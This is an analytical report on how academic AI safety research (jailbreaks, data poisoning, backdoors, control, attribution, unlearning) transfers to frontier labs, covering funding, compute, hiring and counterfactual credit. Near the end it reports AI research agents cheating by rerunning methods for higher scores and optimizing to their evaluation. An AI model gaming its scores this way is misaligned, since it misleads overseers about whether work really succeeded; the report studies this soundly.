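Companies also pay for research that their staff don't write. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that large technology companies funded 10 percent of papers at top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. A paper with only university authors may therefore still reflect a company's priorities.

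### What the conferences published

The most recent count covers the whole field but doesn't separate companies from universities. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent).

Silva and Oduro examined whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities and found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named these communities in its abstract. Their counts by topic are useful here because they based their categories partly on Anthropic's list of research directions. Interpretability, red teaming and alignment training made up 72 percent of the safety papers.

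These numbers depend heavily on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition that focuses on highly capable systems and catastrophic risks. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Roytburg and Miller used a broader one that includes robustness and explainability in ordinary machine learning. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety research and found only 27 percent of them in their own safety category.

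### What Anthropic asks outsiders to study

Labs sometimes say directly what they would like outsiders to work on. In 2025, Anthropic's Alignment Science team published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* for researchers who wanted to know what work AI developers would find useful. The team described it as a "tasting menu" rather than a complete list, and said Anthropic was working on some of the topics but lacked the capacity to invest in many others.

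The table compares several topics from the list with the two counts of papers. The studies divided the field differently, so the rows match only roughly, and the conference papers include some by company researchers.

| Topic on Anthropic's list | Papers by three labs, 2022 to mid-2024 (Delaney and colleagues) | Conference papers, 2020–2025 (Silva and Oduro) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 761 (35%) |
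| Oversight and human feedback | 31 (39%) | 511 (23%) |
| Jailbreaks, robustness and safeguards | 10 (13%) | 673 (31%) |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | 102 (5%) |
| AI control and monitoring | 0 | 20 (1%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 19 (1%) |

Interpretability attracts both labs and universities. Delaney and colleagues suggested that it suits universities because researchers can improve the techniques without access to the largest models and the work leads to publishable papers.

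The row on AI control is the most informative. The three labs had published nothing on the topic by mid-2024. By 2025, Anthropic had made it a main heading on its list, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* recorded a Google DeepMind team working on control and tests of alignment. The labs had evidently taken up an idea outsiders were already developing. Yet only two of the 2,182 conference papers were mainly about control (the other 18 in that row were about monitoring). Silva and Oduro did not count workshop papers, preprints or industry reports, so their data could easily miss a topic that spread through those channels.

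The list also includes requests for better defenses against jailbreaks, especially defenses that adapt to an attacker's earlier behavior. Academic work focuses more on attacks than defenses. Silva and Oduro counted 422 papers on red teaming and 124 on safeguards. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) found that attack papers have also outnumbered defense papers in AI security more broadly since about 2016. Its data came from papers cited in literature surveys, so it underrepresents recent work. Attack papers are still useful to labs, which need attacks to test their defenses.

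A lab may not wait for universities to do the research it requests. In its list, Anthropic says that monitors based on a model's activations need more research before they are reliable enough for products, and warns that a monitor trained on artificial examples may fail on text the model actually produces. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did much of that research themselves when they turned linear probes into safeguards.

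Anthropic asked for unlearning methods that make a model behave almost as if it had never seen the dangerous material, even after someone fine-tunes it to bring the knowledge back. Outside researchers have since proposed several methods, but none has been shown to meet that standard.

The list has no heading for training-data attribution or data poisoning, although Anthropic has published large studies of both. A topic's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that a lab isn't interested in it.

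### What funders pay for

OpenAI has supported outside research by contributing £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* also lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services as supporters. Google DeepMind's public agenda, the 2025 safety plan by Shah and colleagues, mainly describes the company's own approach.

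The fund's first round awarded £27 million to 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each, as the institute announced in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 teams had applied (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*), so about 1 in 13 succeeded.

In *Our priority research areas*, the institute asks how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try. The first question is essentially AI control, so the institute is funding work on a topic that rarely appears at the main conferences.

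The fund also supports more theory than the conferences publish. According to Griffin, its projects include mathematics, learning theory and economics. One supporter quoted on the fund's website praises its search for provable guarantees. In Silva and Oduro's data, agent foundations and alignment theory fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025. Their share fell because other safety research grew much faster, while the number of theory papers rose from about six to about eight. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports a milder decline in theory across AI, from 10 percent of papers at five leading conferences in 2014 to 6 percent in 2024.

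Google DeepMind's researchers noted that formal guarantees don't yet extend to large models, so labs may not be able to use this theory soon. A public funder can support such work for longer than a product team can, but the number of papers produced will be weak evidence of whether a lab can apply them.

AI developers and philanthropists also support the smaller AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a University of Illinois project on the cybersecurity risks of AI agents and a University of Toronto project on how sanctions regulate groups of language-model agents. The Toronto project addresses multi-agent safety, one of the topics Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect.

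### What academics can run and see

Survey results confirm that a shortage of chips limits what researchers outside the largest companies can do. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), which surveyed natural language processing researchers in universities and companies, 57.4 percent of respondents said they had been unable to run experiments because they lacked computing resources. About 88 percent of respondents had access to less than 10 percent of the graphics processing units, so the rest had about 67 times as many per person.

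The number of chips doesn't fully determine whether people feel constrained. Respondents at small companies had some of the fewest chips but reported the least trouble running experiments, perhaps because they were attempting different work. These figures also predate most of the recent growth in AI.

Many useful projects need only modest hardware. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report from a US National Science Foundation workshop, says that few researchers need hundreds of graphics processing units for weeks, but many need interactive access to four to eight. It adds that academics often can't reproduce large-scale results because they also lack the original data and software.

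Access to model parameters matters just as much for safety research. About 38 percent of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study examined a model's internals. Outsiders can usually do this only with open-weight models, as in the early work on jailbreaks and unlearning, or with models they have trained themselves. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness held with Columbia University, argues that open models and tools help more people work on safety, but it doesn't measure how much safety research depends on openness.

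Researchers can't learn how people use a product from open weights. Only 0.8 percent of the safety papers Silva and Oduro studied, or about 17, used evidence from deployed systems. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and found them in 6 percent of university papers on generative AI and 4 percent of company papers.

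The companies have the usage data and still publish little on these subjects, so lack of access can't fully explain this gap. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have commercial and legal reasons not to publicize harm caused by their own products.

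## How much of the transfer happens because researchers change employer?

For influence functions and data poisoning, researchers who had already worked on the method ran the labs' large experiments. But few had simply left a university for a company. Some worked at the lab while still professors or students, and one came from a competing lab. The other methods reached the labs mainly through published papers, joint projects and outside suppliers.

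### A test for the claim

A paper leaves out much of what its authors know, such as which shortcuts they tried and which errors turned out not to matter. A lab can get some of this knowledge by hiring them. Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto gave an example from Anthropic's study in a 2023 talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*. His team first treated EK-FAC as a naive baseline because it seemed too fast to be accurate, then found that it did about as well as the standard method. Grosse had helped invent K-FAC, the technique EK-FAC builds on, so he was unusually well placed to try it.

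Hiring a researcher may explain how a method reached a lab if the researcher worked on it before joining and the lab used it only after the researcher arrived. The hire can't explain the transfer if the researcher learned the method at the lab.

Passing this test doesn't prove that the hire was necessary, because the lab could also have read the paper. Anthropic also passes the second question easily, because it was founded in 2021 and had little time to use any method before its early researchers arrived. "Only afterwards" means only that there is no public record of earlier use.

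### Influence functions at Anthropic

Grosse and his student Juhan Bae pass both parts of the test. In 2022 they published a new account of what influence functions measure, a year before Anthropic's first known work on the method came out. Grosse said that the study relied heavily on Bae's doctoral research. Cem Anil, the third core contributor, was also Grosse's student but was not an author of the 2022 paper.

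The timing suggests that researchers changing employer mattered, because Koh and Liang's paper had been public for six years before anyone applied the method to a model of this size. However, large language models barely existed for much of that time, and Anthropic's own staff also contributed. Nelson Elhage, for instance, built the core infrastructure.

None of the three had to leave the university to do this work. Grosse described himself as a visiting researcher, and Bae and Anil were working at Anthropic as his students. Anil later finished his doctorate and became a research scientist at the company. Grosse's university page lists him as an associate professor at Toronto and a member of technical staff at Anthropic, where he works on training-data attribution. He divides his time between Toronto and Silicon Valley, according to a university news article by Goldberg (2026).

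### TrackStar and goal misgeneralization at Google

Tyler Chang's work on TrackStar is not a case of a method reaching Google because a researcher moved there. He did the work as a student researcher at Google while he was at the University of California, San Diego, but Google already had people working on training data attribution. Its researchers had published a method called TracIn in 2020, and Chang and colleagues built on both TracIn and TRAK, which came from academic researchers.

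Google DeepMind later hired Chang for other work. According to his own page, he works on making Gemini handle many languages, which fits another of his projects, a set of small language models for 350 languages. The student placement gave Google a large attribution study and, later, an employee who works in a different area.

Rohin Shah moved from a university to a lab, but there is little sign that he brought goal misgeneralization with him. He was a doctoral student at UC Berkeley from 2014 to 2020 and worked on systems that learn to assist a person without knowing at first what the person wants, according to *Rohin Shah*, a profile from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). His dissertation was about inferring people's preferences from the current state of the world. He was at DeepMind by January 2021, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021), and he advised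 Langosco's project as a DeepMind employee.

His Berkeley research is closer to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which no lab is known to have used on a frontier model. So is the research of Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the original paper on that method. She has served as Google DeepMind's director of AI safety and alignment while also being an associate professor at Berkeley. This suggests that hiring a method's inventors is not enough to transfer it.

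Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in an interview that it is hard to change how a lab trains its models, partly because the company has to produce a single set of model weights that satisfies perhaps 100 constraints. A change meant to improve safety can interfere with other constraints in ways nobody expected. A researcher who joins a lab can argue for a method, but still has to make it work with everyone else's requirements.

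Shah did bring a wide knowledge of the field. As a student he wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of new research with more than 600 subscribers. That knowledge probably helped him see why Langosco's project mattered, but the newsletter also shows that the ideas were circulating among people who had never worked together.

### Data poisoning at Anthropic

Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini come close to passing. Rando studied poisoning as a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, and Souly and colleagues cite his earlier work with his supervisor, Florian Tramèr, on planting backdoors through human feedback. According to his CV, Rando also helped organize a competition to detect backdoors in language models. He and Carlini worked on Zhang's 2024 study of poisoned pretraining data before Anthropic published the near-constant result with Souly and colleagues in 2025.

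However, Anthropic was already working on backdoors. For its January 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, it trained models with backdoors to test whether safety training would remove them. Rando and Carlini had instead worked on backdoors that outsiders plant in pretraining data. The central hypothesis of the 2025 study came from collaborators who had not joined Anthropic.

Carlini's move was also between companies. He finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2018, spent seven years at Google Brain and Google DeepMind, and announced in March 2025 that he was leaving for Anthropic. He planned to stay for a year, but Willison still described him as working there in a 2026 post. The study lists Rando under both Anthropic and ETH Zurich, so he had not fully left his university when it came out.

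| Researcher | Route to the lab | Worked on the method first? | Lab's known use came only afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and Bae | Worked at Anthropic while at Toronto | Yes | Yes |
| Chang | Student researcher at Google | No sign of it | No |
| Shah | Berkeley doctorate, then DeepMind | No sign of it | Yes |
| Rando | ETH Zurich and Anthropic at once | Yes | Yes for poisoned pretraining data, no for backdoors in general |
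| Carlini | Google DeepMind, then Anthropic | Yes | Yes for poisoned pretraining data, no for backdoors in general |

Ethan Perez is closer to the usual picture of a graduate who takes his research to a company. He wrote his doctoral thesis at New York University on fixing undesirable behavior in language models and joined Anthropic in 2022, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*. But the second question has no clear answer in his case, because his thesis subject is so broad and Anthropic was so new when he joined.

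These researchers are prominent and their careers are easy to follow, so their cases can't show what share of all transfer depends on hiring. When engineers read a paper and use its method without saying so publicly, there is no comparable record.

### Methods that traveled without their inventors

Linear probes have been adopted more widely than any of these methods, since they run in products at both Google and Anthropic. Yoshua Bengio, who introduced them with Guillaume Alain in 2016, stayed in Montreal. Percy Liang, co-author of the 2017 paper on influence functions, stayed at Stanford. Other people picked up both methods from the literature.

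Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, who co-wrote the GCG jailbreak paper, founded Gray Swan, which supplied Anthropic with the Shade attacker. Anthropic could therefore use their expertise without hiring them.

Kolter also joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 while remaining a professor at Carnegie Mellon. He became chair of the board's safety and security committee, which OpenAI said could delay the release of a model. This gives an academic influence over whether a model is judged safe enough to release, but directors don't usually choose the methods engineers use. OpenAI had received the GCG results a year before he joined, so his appointment can't explain how those results reached the company.

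A developer that employs a project's leaders may still adopt only part of their work. Two leaders of the WMDP project are the contacts for Meta's 2026 safety report, which uses the WMDP benchmark but doesn't mention unlearning. They may well have encouraged Meta to use the benchmark, but xAI uses it too, so Meta might have adopted it without them.

### How large is the flow?

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, reported that almost 70 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Most of these graduates don't work on safety, but labs recruit their safety researchers from the same pool.

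Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) used publication records to follow researchers between universities and companies in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*. They found a growing net flow into industry, especially from elite universities. Researchers with more highly cited work were more likely to move. The study also compared how citations changed for researchers who moved and for those who didn't. Moving brought an initial rise in citations, which declined as people spent longer in industry. The decline could mean that companies held back more of their work, or that people switched to projects that produce fewer papers.

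In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) studied AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Students from the affected universities later founded fewer AI startups and raised less money for them. Gofman and Jin thought the most likely explanation was that the students had learned less about AI. Startups are only a rough guide to the effect on safety research, but students need to learn about AI to contribute to either.

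These studies cover the years before the current competition for staff, in which companies also recruit heavily from each other. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (June 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had lost two famous researchers within days, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic. A method that reaches one lab can spread to others this way, but such moves bring nothing new from universities.

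### What each side gains and loses

Carlini (2025) explains in *Career Update* that he chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of frontier models before the company released them. He had also considered starting a nonprofit and, briefly, applying for a faculty position. He thought he was better at technical work than at advising others, so a university might not have gained a good supervisor if he had turned Anthropic down.

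Carlini left Google DeepMind because getting approval to publish had become considerably harder. Anthropic's staff persuaded him that the company treats safety research as something to share, but keeps its work on products and on training the best models private. He acknowledged that he had received "some special treatment" and didn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. A new graduate has much less bargaining power, and a company can change its policy after people join.

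Carlini also pointed out that companies need people who take what researchers already know and build it into products. Those people don't have to be the inventors. For a lab that wants to deploy a published method, a good engineer may be more useful than the professor who wrote the paper.

Universities have reasons to accept shared appointments. In 2024, Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society expanded one research chair into two and gave them to Grosse and David Duvenaud for five-year terms, while both were working with Anthropic. The institute's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* presents their work with Anthropic as part of their expertise in AI safety. The dean said the new appointees would help foster collaboration between disciplines, according to the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*.

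There is some evidence that students benefit. Andrew Wang, a doctoral student supervised by Grosse and Sheila McIlraith, published a paper on better influence estimates at a major conference in 2025, and his co-authors included both supervisors and Bae. If Grosse had left Toronto altogether, Anthropic would have had more of his time, but he would probably have trained fewer people who could work on the method outside Anthropic.

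The loss of independence is harder to measure. A professor who also works for a lab may know more about its models than any outside critic, but has a financial reason to be tactful and may have to keep much of that knowledge private. Even Carlini, who publicly criticized DeepMind's leadership when he left, chose not to publish the details of his complaints. Universities can reduce this problem by keeping enough AI safety faculty who have no ties to a lab, but this becomes harder as more specialists take lab posts.

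Some researchers also return to universities from industry. Duvenaud formerly led Anthropic's Alignment Evaluations team and is an associate professor at Toronto, according to LawZero's *David Duvenaud*. Tramèr spent a year at Google Brain after his doctorate, then set up the group at ETH Zurich where Rando trained. A returning researcher can teach students which problems matter inside a lab, although confidentiality may limit what they can say about how the lab solved them.

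## Would frontier labs have reached the same results without the universities?

Frontier labs would probably have reached most of these results eventually, but it is less clear how long they would have taken or whether they would have disclosed them. The evidence that the delay would have been short is weakest for data poisoning and strongest for optimized jailbreaks, where Google researchers were already looking for the same kind of attack.

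### Measuring credit by delay

If a paper brings forward a discovery that someone else would have made later, it deserves credit for the time in between. Its counterfactual credit is

benefit per month × expected delay in months

Suppose that without the paper there is a 50 percent chance of a 6-month delay, a 30 percent chance of an 18-month delay and a 20 percent chance of a 36-month delay. The expected delay is

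0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 18 + 0.2 × 36 = 3 + 5.4 + 7.2 = 15.6 months.

The most likely delay is only 6 months, but the least likely, 36 months, accounts for almost half of the total. An estimate based only on the most likely delay would therefore understate the paper's contribution.

This calculation assumes that the discovery stays useful for at least three years. If a better method replaces it after 12 months, a delay can lose at most 12 months of benefit, and the expected loss falls to 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 9 months. But those 9 months are three-quarters of the method's useful life, while a loss of 15.6 months would be about a quarter of a five-year life.

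The answer also depends on whether we imagine losing one paper or all universities. Without a particular paper, researchers would still have had the work it built on, but losing the universities would have removed much of that work too, along with the place where many of the labs' staff trained. Nobody can sensibly estimate how long that larger loss would have delayed the labs, so the estimates below mostly concern the loss of one piece of outside work.

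### How often do several people make the same discovery?

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?* The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples." He noted that other scientists repeated many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries without knowing about his work, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that a discovery becomes almost inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are working on the problem.

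Inventions seem to follow the same pattern. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies and says that almost every one was invented independently by two or more teams at nearly the same time.

These lists show that multiple discovery happens, but they are a poor guide to how often, because they leave out most ordinary research. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* cites a survey with a better sample. Of 1,947 academics surveyed in 1966, 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If the respondents were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 percent.

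In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) directly observed races to the same result, using a database where biologists submit the protein structures they work out. The database keeps each structure private until publication. They found 1,611 cases, involving about 5 percent of all projects, in which a second team had submitted the same structure before the first team's result became public. The losing team had already finished, so without the winner, the result would usually have come out only a few months later.

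The biologists put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 percent, when it was about 3 percent. If AI researchers also overestimate this risk, a lab employee's feeling that "someone was about to do this anyway" is weak evidence that anyone was.

Clancy used these rates to estimate how long an idea might go undiscovered if its first discoverer dropped it. The table extends his calculation to a shorter period and a higher rate.

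| Chance of discovery each year | Still undiscovered after 2 years | Still undiscovered after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 67% |
| 3% | 94% | 54% |
| 10% | 81% | 12% |
| 50% | 25% | About 1 in a million |

An average delay of 15.6 months implies a chance of about 54 percent a year that someone else makes the discovery, far above the rates Clancy found for typical papers. A chance that high is plausible only for a problem that many people are working on. At 10 percent a year, the rate he suggests for important ideas, someone else would very likely make the discovery within 20 years, but in four cases out of five no one would have made it after two years.

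Important problems do attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found a similar imbalance across science. If each discovery had one discoverer on average and they all worked independently, only about 1 discovery in 270 would have five or more. In the actual data, discoveries with many discoverers were much more common than this kind of model predicts. However, they used a loose standard, counting papers as the same discovery if later work cited them in place of the same earlier work. By that standard, Alan Turing's and Alonzo Church's accounts of computation are the same discovery, for example.

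Clancy concludes that an idea is likely to have several potential discoverers if its importance is clear in advance, while ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterward depend more on the people who first found them.

Publication makes it harder to tell whether labs would have found a result on their own, because researchers stop looking for a result once they can read it. Wars provide partial evidence because they interrupt this exchange. During the First World War, citations to papers from the opposing side fell by 85 percent, and the two sides' research topics became less similar. Clancy also describes Soviet mathematicians who had studied a problem that stumped a Harvard professor for 20 years. Labs cut off from universities might likewise have studied different questions instead of making the same discoveries.

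### What was already under way in each case

Optimized jailbreaks have the clearest precursors. In 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues used gradients to find short strings that pushed language models toward a chosen output on many inputs. AutoPrompt, which Taylor Shin and colleagues published in 2020, used a similar search to find effective prompts. GCG changed one step of AutoPrompt's search by testing replacement tokens across all positions in the string instead of picking one position and testing tokens there.

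In June 2023, a month before the GCG paper, Nicholas Carlini and others at Google and several universities published *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They found that existing text attacks usually failed against chat models. But the attacks also failed on test problems known to have solutions, which suggested that they were too weak to show whether the models were safe. The researchers predicted that better text attacks would work.

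Without the GCG paper, someone would probably have found a similar attack within a year. This is the firmest of the five inferences, but the two 2023 papers were not independent discoveries, because Carlini and Milad Nasr worked on both. Much of the earlier work on text attacks also came from universities. The safeguards depended even less on GCG, since people were already jailbreaking models by hand and OpenAI had released a classifier for harmful text in 2022.

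DeepMind had been studying specification gaming, a problem related to goal misgeneralization. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues there published an overview of it in 2020. In one example, a robot that was supposed to stack a red block earned its reward by flipping the block over, because the reward measured the height of the block's bottom face. Krakovna later co-wrote DeepMind's goal misgeneralization paper.

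Without the universities, DeepMind would probably have noticed a year or two later that agents can fail even when their rewards are correct (moderate confidence). Its interest in wrong rewards doesn't prove this, but it also had an agent that followed a bad partner into penalties, and it employed Rohin Shah, who was already thinking about the problem. The value of each month gained is harder to judge, because there is no public evidence that the concept has changed a product.

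Labs were testing for hazardous knowledge before WMDP came out in March 2024. Anthropic said in July 2023 that it had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts testing its models. In January 2024, OpenAI described an experiment with 100 participants on whether GPT-4 helped people with tasks related to biological threats. Labs would almost certainly have run such tests without WMDP.

Frontier labs had less reason than universities to publish a test that competitors and critics could use for free. WMDP deserves credit mainly for letting outsiders compare models and safety methods, though we can only guess how long that would have taken without it. Its unlearning method deserves little credit for making lab models safer, because no frontier lab is known to use it. The outsiders who exposed the weaknesses of unlearning may deserve more, because Anthropic cited their work in support of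 filtering pretraining data.

Google also had its own research on training-data attribution. Two years after TracIn, another Google team applied influence functions to models with hundreds of millions of parameters. Some lab would probably have attempted a much larger study within a few years. The evidence for this is moderately strong for attribution in general but weak for Anthropic's method, which relied on mathematics mostly from university researchers. TrackStar doesn't settle whether another lab would have done this independently, because its developers could read Anthropic's study.

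Data poisoning seems closest to one of Clancy's fragile ideas. The 2024 study of poisoned pretraining had company researchers and substantial compute, but it didn't test whether an attack needs a fixed number of documents. Without the outsiders who proposed this idea, the labs might have missed the pattern for several years. This inference is the weakest because it rests largely on one missed opportunity. Much of the credit would also go to the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which aren't universities.

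### Is the credit small or large?

Labs have more compute than universities, larger teams and a commercial reason to find flaws before their customers do. There are also several labs. If three of them each have an independent 20 percent chance of making a discovery in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent.

This argument is good for problems that embarrass a company or cost it money, such as jailbreaks, but weaker for problems with no immediate commercial cost. For example, the lab papers that Delaney and colleagues counted included none on AI control or multi-agent risks.

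The calculation also assumes that the first lab to make a discovery shares it with the others. If all three keep their discoveries private, each waits an average of five years to make its own. A company that found GCG might have quietly fixed its own model, leaving its competitors exposed and its customers unaware of the risk. University researchers instead published attacks on several companies' products at once.

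Publication also lets outsiders check the labs' work. Outsiders did most of the retraining experiments that tested attribution scores. If the labs had done all of this research privately, they might have had the same methods but less reliable evidence of how well those methods work.

Even a modest delay can matter when models improve quickly. If a company releases a new flagship every four months, a 15.6-month delay leaves about four flagships without a safeguard. The last would probably be the most capable, so the benefit lost per month would rise during the delay.

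Universities probably deserve less credit for the defenses labs now run than for published attacks, shared tests and evidence that a method fails. Labs have strong reasons to build defenses but weaker reasons to publish the other three.

### When AI agents do the research

AI agents may shorten these delays by trying many more ideas than people can. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* examined whether such agents could help with scalable oversight, which means supervising models that are smarter than people. A larger test followed in August.

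Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix in small open-weight models. The problems included deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each one:

1. Four agents reviewed the published research.
2. Five others each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor had to approve the code.
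3. Each agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five safety benchmarks.
4. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. Closing 90 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 percent on another gives √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30 percent, instead of the ordinary average of 50 percent. A method scored zero if any benchmark failed to improve.

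The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their top methods also improved results on unseen benchmarks, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers closed 20 percent, according to Anthropic. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour.

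The comparison's design heavily favors the agents. The people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could learn from each result. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead is luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities, and a second attempt might have fixed that. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at frontier labs might have produced stronger ideas.

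The agents depended heavily on earlier human research. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a 2023 paper. Many of their jailbreak defenses used a 2024 discovery about how models represent refusal. Adversarial suffixes were one of the three attacks in the jailbreak tests.

When the researchers removed the literature review from the sycophancy experiment, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. They ran each version only once, so the difference could be noise. The test may also understate the value of published research, since Claude probably learned about much of it in training.

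In another experiment, the researchers started each of 30 runs from a human idea. These runs did no better than 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. That suggests the agents didn't need a person to pick the first idea, but the agents in both groups had read the same human-written literature.

In an experiment closer to a lab's real work, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated behavior test, compared with 72 percent for the released version. However, the agents had optimized for that test, which covered only the ten known problems. On this evidence, automated alignment research counts as "studied at lab scale."

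Even so, a lab with such agents could probably reproduce a university's fix for a well-measured problem quickly, so the university would deserve less credit for finding it first. The agents can't do the same for a problem that nobody has measured, because they need a score to optimize.

AI agents may also produce convincing mistakes. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method for another chance at a higher score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Davidsen Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry more about unintentional errors in research that is hard to judge. If neither people nor agents notice these errors, a lab could wrongly conclude that its next model is safe. Universities could still earn substantial credit by finding failures that no one yet measures, building tests for them and checking the agents' work.
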